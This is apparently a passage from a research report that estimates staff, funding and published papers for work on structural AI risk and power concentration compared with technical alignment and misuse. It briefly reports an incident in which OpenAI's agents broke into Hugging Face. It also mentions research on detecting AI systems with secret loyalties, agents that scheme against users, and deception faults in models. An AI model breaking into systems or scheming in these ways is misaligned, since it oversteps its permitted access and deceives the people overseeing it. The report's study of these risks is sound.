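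A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge objected that the figure of 25 FTEs for the centre was too high. The centre covers a broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and the researcher thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI. The figures for other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, are probably too high for the same reason. Lowering the centre's figure from 25 to about 6 barely changes the structural share, because 19 FTEs is a small number compared with 1,104.

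Work on ethics and the humanities may seem irrelevant to someone interested in transformative AI, but it may still bear on how institutions come to depend less on people. If so, a stricter definition of AI safety would make the total more accurate but, more importantly, exclude some of the researchers most likely to study structural risk.

Most critics thought the totals were too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) argued that the post measures only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that plenty of others, especially in academia, work on safety without the label. The post lists CHAI with 10 FTEs, but the researcher thought 18 was closer. Many Chinese groups were also missing. McAleese accepted that he was using staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field.

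Another commenter noticed that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, as McAleese found more people who had already been working on safety. The commenter suggested that if this pattern continues, the current technical figure may be too low by 50–100%. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604. If the structural figures stayed the same, the narrow share would fall to about 1% and the wider one to 2.5–3%.

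But the structural figures would probably change. This method most often misses academics without a safety label, and structural risk draws on economics, law and political science, where very few people would use that label. One commenter pointed to a "gigantic literature" in social science on AI governance and policies to prevent existential risks. The method may therefore undercount structural work more than technical work, but nobody has sampled university departments to check.

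### Two estimates for power concentration

Two people have directly estimated how many people work on extreme power concentration. In the 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar wrote that the organisation knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, with fewer doing so full time. In 2026 a member of EuroSafeAI wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that perhaps a dozen people worked on the problem full time. The member named Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main organisations and mentioned some scattered work elsewhere.

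These figures are closer than they look, because a few dozen people, some of them part time, could easily be the same field as a dozen full-time staff plus some occasional contributors. For example, 36 people who each spend a third of their time on a problem make up 12 FTEs. The lower figure also fits the table above, in which Forethought and Formation Research have 10 FTEs between them. But this isn't strong confirmation, because both figures rest on much the same short list of organisations, and neither estimate came with a list of names.

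Both estimates cover only part of structural risk, and both include deliberate power grabs, which most definitions of structural risk leave out. They may exclude researchers who study how people could lose influence without any small group gaining it. The LessWrong post, for instance, does not name ACS. 80,000 Hours also excludes the many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society who try to prevent ordinary concentrations of power, so "a few dozen" covers only direct effort.

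Both authors want the field to grow. The LessWrong post says that far too few people work on the problem and openly advertises the author's own group. Someone who hopes to recruit has a reason to define the field narrowly. But people inside a tiny field probably know most of the others in it, so their guesses may be better informed than an outsider's. The 80,000 Hours profile tempers its call for much more effort by warning that badly executed plans could backfire and advising most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

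This evidence suggests that 12 to 20 people worked full-time on extreme power concentration in 2025 and early 2026. Adding the five FTEs working on gradual disempowerment at ACS gives perhaps 17 to 25. A true narrow count above 100 would be surprising, because the people who know the field best would have had to overlook most of it. The middle count is much less certain because it depends on how much general governance research is included.

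### Staff inside AI companies

The 2025 count is least reliable for AI companies. McAleese gave OpenAI 15 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40, a total of 85. He looked for teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. A commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

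A later count is much higher. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column on a news-digest site, Olson counted about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three.

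Olson's 373 is more than four times McAleese's 85, and hiring over a few months can't explain most of the difference. Olson and McAleese probably counted different jobs. A "safety" employee might do alignment research, attack a model to find its weaknesses, moderate abuse or write policy, and Mentat notes that the column didn't define the term. Replacing 85 with 373 in the 2025 data would bring the whole field to about 1,390 FTEs and lower the narrow structural share to 1.1%.

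Neither source shows how many company employees work on structural risk, though some certainly do. For example, Dafoe co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, and AI companies employ economists who study how AI affects jobs. Those economists would fall in the middle count, but a survey of safety teams probably wouldn't include them.

There is a similar gap for misuse. The closest category in the 2025 count is AI security, with five organisations and 21 FTEs, but it leaves out nearly all the relevant people. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous uses, but its 50 technical FTEs are counted under evaluations. Company employees who block harmful requests may not be counted anywhere. Misuse research is surely much larger than structural risk research, but no public headcount supports a precise ratio.

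Safety researchers at companies are also becoming harder to count from outside. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Once safety researchers work in the same teams as other researchers, a LinkedIn search will identify fewer of them, even if they do the same work as before.

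OpenAI has since published a measure of its researchers' contributions to each subject, in workweeks, that doesn't depend on job titles. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company cautions that the measure is a proxy for where effort went, not a full record of hours. Even so, the rise is large enough that Olson's figure for OpenAI may already be well out of date.

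### When AI does some of the research

Headcounts have become a worse measure of research effort because AI agents can do part of a researcher's work and may have helped some fields far more than others.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers now rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over, so these increases may not show exactly how much the agents improved. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The 80,000 Hours scoring table counts $100,000 a year as one person, or about $400 per working day, so the median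 OpenAI researcher's agents cost about six times as much as the table allows for a person.

Agents' working time has grown just as quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But running time is a poor guide to output, because an agent may be much slower or faster than a person at the same task.

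In a survey from the same OpenAI research, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, so each person counts for about 1.7. If all technical safety researchers gained that much and structural and governance researchers gained nothing, the narrow share of 1.4% would fall to 1.0%. If every agent workday instead counted as a human workday, each technical researcher would count for 4.1 people and the share would fall to 0.5%. These calculations show that the share of effective labor can fall even when headcounts stay the same, but both exaggerate the drop, because structural researchers use AI too and few nonprofits can spend as much on agents as OpenAI does.

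Technical alignment also offers the clearest examples of AI doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents that tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It then used the result to choose its next attempt, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

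A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several tests for each fault, and a method had to improve results on every one to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and they kept one test hidden from the agents to check that an improvement was real.

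Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

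In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that similar agents also outperformed people on a more open-ended problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them, so cheap agents could add a lot of effort without changing the number of researchers.

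Chen and colleagues chose their faults partly because public tests already existed for them. With a test, an agent can learn within an hour whether its idea worked, without relying on a person's fallible judgement. Research on structural risk rarely has comparable tests. For example, an agent could write 150 answers overnight on whether a government that lived on revenue from AI companies would neglect its citizens, but no score would show which one was right. A person would have to read them and weigh each against the history of oil states and much other evidence.

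AI labour probably helps more with well-specified technical work than with structural research at present. This is an inference from what the agents do best, because no one appears to have compared their effect on the two fields directly. Some of OpenAI's findings fit it. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs for problems, a narrow task with clear signs of failure, and The Next Web reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what they produced. Researchers on power concentration are still deciding which questions to ask, so their work probably needs more of that planning than most technical projects do.

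The gap may not last. The AI evaluation organisation METR reports that the model capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That progress may carry over to structural research, some of which is already well specified. An economist studying how automation has affected workers' share of income can have agents collect the data, run hundreds of regressions and check the code, which may save as much time as agents save an alignment researcher. A philosopher trying to define disempowerment would probably gain less, although each counts as one FTE.

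## How much money goes to structural risk?

Before 2026, the only public grant round that named AI-driven power concentration as its purpose was worth at most $4 million. A second round closed in July 2026, but its awards are not public. Technical work receives far more. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

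### The $4 million round

In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours wrote that as of September 2025 it knew of one public grant round on the subject, a $4 million programme, though more funding was available privately. It almost certainly meant the round in the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced that round in a newsletter titled *New $4 million grants program!*

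The institute expected to award between $1 million and $4 million in total, for projects of up to three years. It reviewed proposals in 2024 and funded 13 projects. Spread over three years, the full $4 million comes to about $1.3 million a year, which is equivalent to 13 full-time staff in the 80,000 Hours scoring table.

Much of the money funded work other than academic research. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain political and military influence. Two newsrooms, CalMatters and The Markup, are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is simulating online discussions to test defences against AI-powered manipulation.

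The grants also varied greatly in size. The institute expected most projects to cost between $100,000 and $500,000, but the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1,661,750. That is at least two-fifths of the whole round if the institute kept to its ceiling for the round. OpenMined is building a prototype that lets news organisations and other data owners keep their content on their own computers, decide how AI companies use it and charge for each query. The Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* lists $80,300 for forecasting how power structures might become permanent.

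### Tagging ten grants

OpenMined's project might shift some bargaining power from AI companies to their suppliers, but its main product is software for sharing data. It counts as work on structural risk under some definitions but not others, and the same is true of the work funded by a large part of the $4 million.

The table below classifies ten of the institute's grants. Nine come from the power concentration round, and the tenth, for the Unmasking AI initiative, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. The narrow count includes grants whose summaries are about the concentration or entrenchment of power. The middle count adds grants that address one AI-specific mechanism. "In part" marks projects that are largely about something else.

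| Grant | Narrow | Middle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI developers' power (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) | Yes | Yes | Covers influence over politics, information and the military |
| Index of AI-enabled power concentration | Yes | Yes | Measures the risk in all types of government |
| Forecasts of lock-in (Formation Research) | Yes | Yes | Concerns power structures that become permanent |
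| Review of AI-enabled mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | Maps likely routes to power concentration |
| Reporting on AI lobbying (CalMatters and The Markup) | No | Yes | Tracks how AI companies shape legislation |
| Antitrust and national security (Institute for Security and Technology) | No | Yes | Advises agencies on competition cases against AI companies |
| Paid access to data (OpenMined) | No | Yes | Could strengthen data owners against AI companies |
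| Defences against manipulation (Mila) | No | In part | Protects public debate, but largely from misuse |
| Safeguards for open models (Center for AI Safety) | No | In part | Open models may spread power, but the safeguards are against misuse |
| Unmasking AI | No | In part | Covers Big Tech's ties to governments along with other ethical risks |

The narrow count includes four of the ten grants. The middle count includes seven in full and three in part, or 8.5 if each partial grant counts as half. Someone who relied on the programme's name would instead put all nine of its grants in the narrow count.

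The choice can matter much more in dollars. Formation Research's $80,300 is in both the narrow and middle counts, while OpenMined's $1,661,750 is only in the middle one. These two grants therefore add $1,742,050 to the middle count, nearly 22 times what they add to the narrow one. Without OpenMined's grant, the round contained at most $2.3 million of narrow funding, or less than $800,000 a year over three years. Excluding the lobbying, antitrust, manipulation and open-model projects would reduce that further.

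Some grants are hard to tag even with a clear rule. The Ford Foundation's grant *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* gives the AI Now Institute $367,500 to study "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". The industry was powerful long before advanced AI, so the title alone fits the broad count. But AI Now mainly studies AI, so the grant probably fits better in the middle count.

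The Cooperative AI Foundation's published list of grants includes $150,974 for a project called "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams". The middle count includes multi-agent research only if the AI systems have different owners. Someone tagging grants by title alone would have to guess whether this project meets that condition.

### Longview's request for proposals

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes its own grants, ran a more explicit programme in 2026. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which had a deadline of 2 July, offered initial grants that were typically between $100,000 and $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months. It also offered individuals about three months of funding to move into the field.

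The request has twelve priority areas:

1. Foundational research
2. Monitoring of relations between governments and AI companies
3. Detection of secret loyalties in AI systems
4. AI company policies
5. AI that follows the law
6. Oversight of AI in government
7. Misuse of autonomous weapons
8. Mass surveillance
9. Political economy
10. AI tools for citizens
11. Computing capacity in democracies
12. Field-building

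To count as "targeted", a proposal should address a specific way in which AI could lead to extreme power concentration, or a defence against it. Longview contrasts this with work on AI safety, existing inequalities or technology policy in general. For example, a study of how a government might treat its citizens once most of its revenue came from AI would fit well, but a study of why wealth inequality has risen since 1980 would not. Defences need not be specific to AI, since courts and inspectors general guard against many kinds of abuse.

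This rule should make the awards easier to tag than most grants, but it doesn't match the definition of structural risk. It includes work on deliberate power grabs, such as detecting a model that secretly serves one executive, and it leaves out some structural work. On autonomous weapons, Longview is less interested in crisis escalation, one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples of structural risk. And because the request concerns control by a small group of people, it doesn't directly target futures in which AI systems themselves end up with power.

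The ninth area, political economy, is closest to research on gradual disempowerment. It covers labour's falling share of income, mass unemployment and governments that no longer depend on their citizens for revenue. If Longview divided its money by area, the amount for political economy would be the most useful figure.

Longview Philanthropy also says in its request that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities, which it wants to push to take continued AI progress seriously. Yet it calls the field nascent and says that too few people work on it directly. These statements can both be true, since many lawyers study surveillance, for instance, but few study what happens when AI makes it cheap to watch every judge and protester. The request therefore supports the claim that direct work is scarce, but it doesn't show that researchers would be starting from nothing.

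The page gives no total budget or list of awards, and no public list seems to have appeared since. At the typical grant sizes, ten awards could cost anywhere from $1 million to $20 million a year, so the round could be smaller than the Future of Life Institute's or many times larger.

### The largest AI safety funders

Most money for AI safety comes from funders with much broader programmes. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, collects figures for eleven of them. They add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, though many are guesses and some grants appear twice because one funder gives money to another. These are the five that the digest expects to give the most in 2026:

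| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Work closest to structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | AI governance |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Extreme power concentration |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Economic impact of AI, which it funds separately |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Legal and technical limits on AI |

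None of these totals shows how much goes to structural risk. Macroscopic, for example, also funds work on misuse and AI welfare. Its research on cooperation might belong in the middle count, but the digest gives no separate figure for it.

Coefficient Giving matters most because of its size. When it was called Open Philanthropy, its *Request for proposals* on AI governance covered six areas: technical governance, policy development, AI company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. None is specifically about structural risk or power concentration, and the request's main examples of catastrophe are malicious misuse and loss of control. But a legal project on antitrust or a strategic study of how institutions might fail could have qualified, so some of the resulting grants may belong in the middle count.

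The funder later closed that request, but it expected its governance grants to keep growing in 2026, according to a later version of the page, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. It wanted its staff to spend more time finding important gaps themselves and less time reviewing applications. Grants made this way may be harder to spot, because no public call describes what they are for.

A single large grant can also fund more structural work than a dedicated programme. Coefficient Giving reports that its staff recommended $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. If a tenth of the grant went to questions such as how automation affects workers' incomes, it would add $2.3 million a year to the middle count, while the Future of Life Institute's round would add at most $1.3 million a year. The tenth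 is hypothetical because the published figure doesn't divide the grant by subject.

Relevant funding can also appear under headings that have little to do with AI safety. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call on global health and wellbeing "in an Era of Transformative AI". The funder wanted projects on understanding, governing and preparing for AI's effects on society, and offered grants from under $100,000 to over $1 million. Some of these grants would probably belong in the middle count.

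The funder digest leaves out public science funders, AI companies' programmes on the economics of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which has a grant programme for "systemic AI safety". All three are plausible sources of money for the middle count. Economists often rely on public grants, so leaving out science funders probably lowers the structural total by a larger proportion than the technical one.

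### Pledges and payments

Announced sums for AI philanthropy are often much larger than what has been paid so far. For example, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, pledged a total of $500 million (Abdullahi, *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*). In May 2026 the coalition announced just over $18 million in grants, less than 4% of its pledge.

Most of the $18 million had not yet been awarded. Cummings (2026) reported that twelve organisations had received $500,000 each, or $6 million in total, but the same article also gives their total as $8 million. Humanity AI (2026) later invited US nonprofits to apply for a further $10 million in September. By then, the coalition had awarded the twelve organisations between 1% and 2% of its pledge.

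Only some of this money concerns structural risk. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants for civil rights advocacy, foreign-policy analysis and community-driven AI research. The open call supports projects in education, culture, and labour and the economy. In labour and the economy, Humanity AI wants AI to enhance people's work instead of replacing it, which is directly relevant to whether the economy will continue to need people. But the call is for community-led projects, many of which may not involve research.

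The OpenAI Foundation has moved faster, though for a different purpose. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The grants help local services, arts groups and newsrooms explore uses of AI. A count of all philanthropy on "AI and society" would include this $50 million, which is over twelve times the power concentration round, but little of it is likely to pay for research on structural risk.

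Much larger sums depend on the stock market. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai) valued Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund at $48 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If it came true and 0.1% of the money went to structural risk, the field would receive $40 million a year.

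This money could create a conflict of interest. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. The conflict is especially awkward for research on power concentration, because a donor whose wealth comes from AI shares may be funding efforts to study, and perhaps limit, the power that makes the shares valuable.

Funders can also take years to pay out approved grants. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The Future of Life Institute approves multi-year projects one year at a time and requires progress reports before later instalments. Adding the institute's recommended amounts to Coefficient's commitments and Humanity AI's pledge would therefore mix money at three stages.

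### Technical alignment, misuse and AI ethics

The best recent figures for technical alignment funding come from Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its 2026 grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is 40 times the maximum size of the power concentration round.

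These figures include more than alignment research. They count security work, which can help prevent misuse by stopping criminals from stealing a model, and fieldbuilding, which may train people who go on to study structural risk. They also come from only one funder and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even so, alignment research clearly receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

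A total for misuse is harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 recipients, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One grant funds the use of AI to detect biological threats, which is relevant to misuse, but another funds monitoring for agents that scheme against their users, which is closer to alignment.

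Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are much larger. They rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by the time of its announcement. But biosecurity also covers natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so these figures are not totals for AI misuse. A defensible estimate for misuse would require checking each grant's purpose. Some grants would still be hard to classify, because a better system for detecting new pathogens would be useful whether or not AI helped create them.

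AI ethics has the least usable funding total because so much related money goes to applying AI for good rather than to research. BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race* reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $75.8 million in 2025 for "public-purpose AI", including work in newsrooms, clinics and classrooms. A clinic that adopts a diagnostic tool may benefit its patients without producing any research on discrimination or privacy. The $75.8 million is therefore too broad a measure of the foundation's support for AI ethics research. A total for the whole field would also need to include universities and many other foundations.

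### Money that grant lists miss

Company budgets are probably the largest omission. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the Future of Life Institute expected to spend on most projects. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much they spend on studying the economic and political effects of AI, but they almost certainly spend much more on technical safety, given the size of their safety teams.

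Private gifts are also hard to count. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, who don't have to announce them. Open Philanthropy said in its governance request that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in its recommendations. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered seed funding, consulting contracts and introductions to funders for people who wanted to work on the problem. A small project could start this way and never appear in a grant database.

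General support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, is also hard to divide by topic because the database shows the amount but not what the staff worked on. If Forethought received $1 million in general support, for example, some would pay for research on coups and some for research on how quickly AI might improve itself, and only Forethought could say how much went to each.

Grant lists also understate what universities contribute. Longview limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of a project's direct costs, and the Future of Life Institute caps overhead at 15%, so a university may have to cover the rest. A political scientist who studies AI as part of an ordinary job may not need a grant. These contributions are small per person, but they could add up in the middle and broad counts, where academics are most common.

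The headcount provides a rough check on the narrow total. If 17 people worked full-time on these problems in 2025, they would have cost about $2 million at $100,000 each, the figure in the 80,000 Hours scoring table. If 25 people did, they would have cost about $6 million at $250,000 each, which allows for higher salaries and overheads. Much of the Future of Life Institute's round went to journalists and software developers, so it can explain only a small part of this spending. Private gifts and general support therefore probably paid for most of the field.

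On that estimate, Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding were about 60 to 175 times all spending in the narrow count. The staff ratio was about 40 to one. Longview's awards could narrow the gap in dollars. If they came to $20 million a year and the rest of the field still spent $6 million, a $1 billion commitment by Coefficient Giving would be about 38 times the $26 million total.

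## How much research on structural risk is published?

In the largest recent count of conference papers, about 2% of AI safety papers and 3% of AI ethics papers were on the topics closest to structural risk. But nobody seems to have published a count with a category for structural risk itself, and much of the research appears in places existing counts don't cover.

### Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences

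For that count, Silva and Oduro had language models classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing. The other three cover AI ethics and supplied only 2.5% of the papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers (6.0%).

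The models classified papers by title and abstract in two stages. In the first, a model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, the model kept only papers that had safety or ethics as a main aim rather than a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and the model gave each a primary topic.

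The second pass also recorded whether an abstract mentioned any harm from AI to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Such a mention appeared in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. General references to catastrophic risk did not count, so the 11% probably understates how many safety researchers had harm to people in mind.

Still, most of the safety papers study models rather than society. About 94% rely on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and fewer than 1% draw on systems in use. Researchers can't easily learn how institutions come to depend less on people without studying institutions, so a field with these methods is unlikely to produce much research on structural risk unless researchers set out to do it.

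### The topics closest to structural risk

The classification has 19 safety topics and 20 ethics topics, none of which is structural risk. The International AI Safety Report's definition of safety includes systemic risks, but Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition because AI companies use it in their safety frameworks.

The table lists the topics that come closest, with examples of unrelated work that each might include.

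| Topic | Class | Papers | Unrelated work it might include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | Safety | 19 | Teams of agents built by one developer |
| Policy and governance | Safety | 21 | Rules on testing for weapons risks |
| Strategy and forecasting | Safety | 6 | Predictions of when AI will reach some ability |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 | Pay and conditions of people who label data |
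| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 | Energy use of data centres |
| Surveillance and policing | Ethics | 27 | Racial bias in predictive policing |
| Public-sector AI | Ethics | 25 | Errors in a benefits system |

The three safety topics have 46 papers, or 2.1% of the 2,182 safety papers. The four ethics topics have 143, or 3.4% of the 4,226 ethics papers. Together they have 189 papers over six years, about one in 370 of those the conferences accepted.

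These shares could be too high, because many of the 189 papers probably have little to do with structural risk. If the average relevance weight of all 189 were a quarter, they would count as about 47 papers.

The 2.1% and 3.4% could also be too low. Relevant papers may be under other topics, such as "misinformation and public discourse", with 187 papers, or "regulation and standards", with 140. Adding both would raise the ethics share from 3.4% to 11%. Others may have dropped out earlier. For instance, a game-theoretic model of competition between AI developers could easily end up under "everything else". The two percentages are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds, and show only that structural risk is not a large, visible part of either field at these conferences.

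Papers on structural risk are hard to classify. Kulveit and colleagues published the best-known one at one of the ten conferences, so it may be among the 69,290 papers. If so, a model could reasonably have classified it as a safety paper, under "strategy and forecasting", or as an ethics paper, under "environmental and societal impact". Readers couldn't tell from either label that it was about structural risk.

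The share of safety research on these topics doesn't seem to have grown. The three safety topics fall into two groups, which also include research on supervising advanced AI. Together, these groups had about three of the 34 safety papers in 2020 and about 7% of a much larger total in 2025. Most of the growth in safety papers came from work on attacking language models and constraining what they do.

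The same data allow a rough comparison with technical alignment. Interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge) have 1,272 papers in total, about 28 times as many as the 46 in the safety topics closest to structural risk.

The classes most relevant to misuse are red-teaming (422 papers), safeguards (124), dangerous-capability evaluations (11) and biorisk (1). Together they contain 558 papers, about 12 times as many as the 46 on structural risk. But red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and much of it doesn't address a particular misuse. Excluding red-teaming leaves 136 misuse papers, about three times as many as on structural risk.

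### How far to trust the labels

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a second language model from a different developer. They reported how often the two models agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 0 means that the models agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first pass, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper, but kappa was only 0.46.

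The second score, kappa, is much lower because most papers passed. If both models had answered at random but kept their rates of yes answers, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. Their actual agreement was 13 percentage points higher, out of a possible 28, which gives 13 ÷ 28 = 0.46. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one answer dominates. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79.

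These scores compare two language models, so they can't reveal mistakes that both models made. One of the two researchers also labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. The researcher agreed with the main model about a paper's main aim in 29 of 34 cases, but agreed with its first-pass decisions in only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. This is less worrying because the first pass was meant to keep too many papers.

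The check provides almost no information about the topics closest to structural risk. The models' labels agreed well on broad groups of topics (kappa 0.83), but the sample contained only about 100 safety papers, chosen almost entirely at random. At a share of 2.1%, about two of those would have been on multi-agent safety, governance or strategy. If the model had mislabelled a third of such papers across the whole collection, the check would probably not have shown it.

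The definition of safety affects the results more than labelling errors do. Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified many of the same papers for a study of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. The two pairs largely agreed on what counts as ethics. But in their first pass, Silva and Oduro agreed with only 27% of 1,882 safety labels from Roytburg and Miller. They put 31% of those papers under reliability and 32% in a category for everything else, mostly because Roytburg and Miller counted general work on making models robust as safety.

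A broader definition of safety research would make structural risk look more neglected, even if the number of papers on it stayed the same. For example, if the definition tripled the number of safety papers but added none on the three topics closest to structural risk, those topics' share would fall from 2.1% to 0.7%.

### Research from companies and universities

Counting by institution gives a similar result. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that researchers at five companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability and sorted those into eight categories.

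None of the eight categories is structural risk, but three could include it: policy and governance, multi-agent and agentic safety, and post-deployment risks. Post-deployment risks are closer to structural risk than the name suggests, because they include how commercial incentives shape AI products. The companies consistently gave policy and post-deployment risks low priority, and their research on agent safety was notably scarce.

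Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. These figures don't measure research on structural risk, since a paper on mistakes in medical advice would match, while one on how AI affects competition between states probably wouldn't. They are also shares of all generative AI papers, so they aren't comparable with the 2.1% of safety papers above.

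Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publicise problems with their own products. If so, companies should be even less keen to study whether their whole industry is weakening people's influence. But the universities' share was only about two percentage points higher, even though they don't sell chatbots. This may be partly because companies keep most data on how people use AI to themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, since universities could study many structural questions without that data.

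An older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories. It found no papers on multi-agent safety, while 39% were on making better use of human feedback and 24% were on interpretability. Delaney and colleagues thought multi-agent safety research might progress slowly without outside funding, because they didn't expect the companies to gain much more reason to pursue this research.

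That zero doesn't cover structural risk as a whole, because Delaney and colleagues looked only at technical ways to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They excluded "systemic AI safety", which tries to reduce risk by changing the setting in which AI systems operate. Economists or policy researchers at the same companies could have published any number of papers without changing the count.

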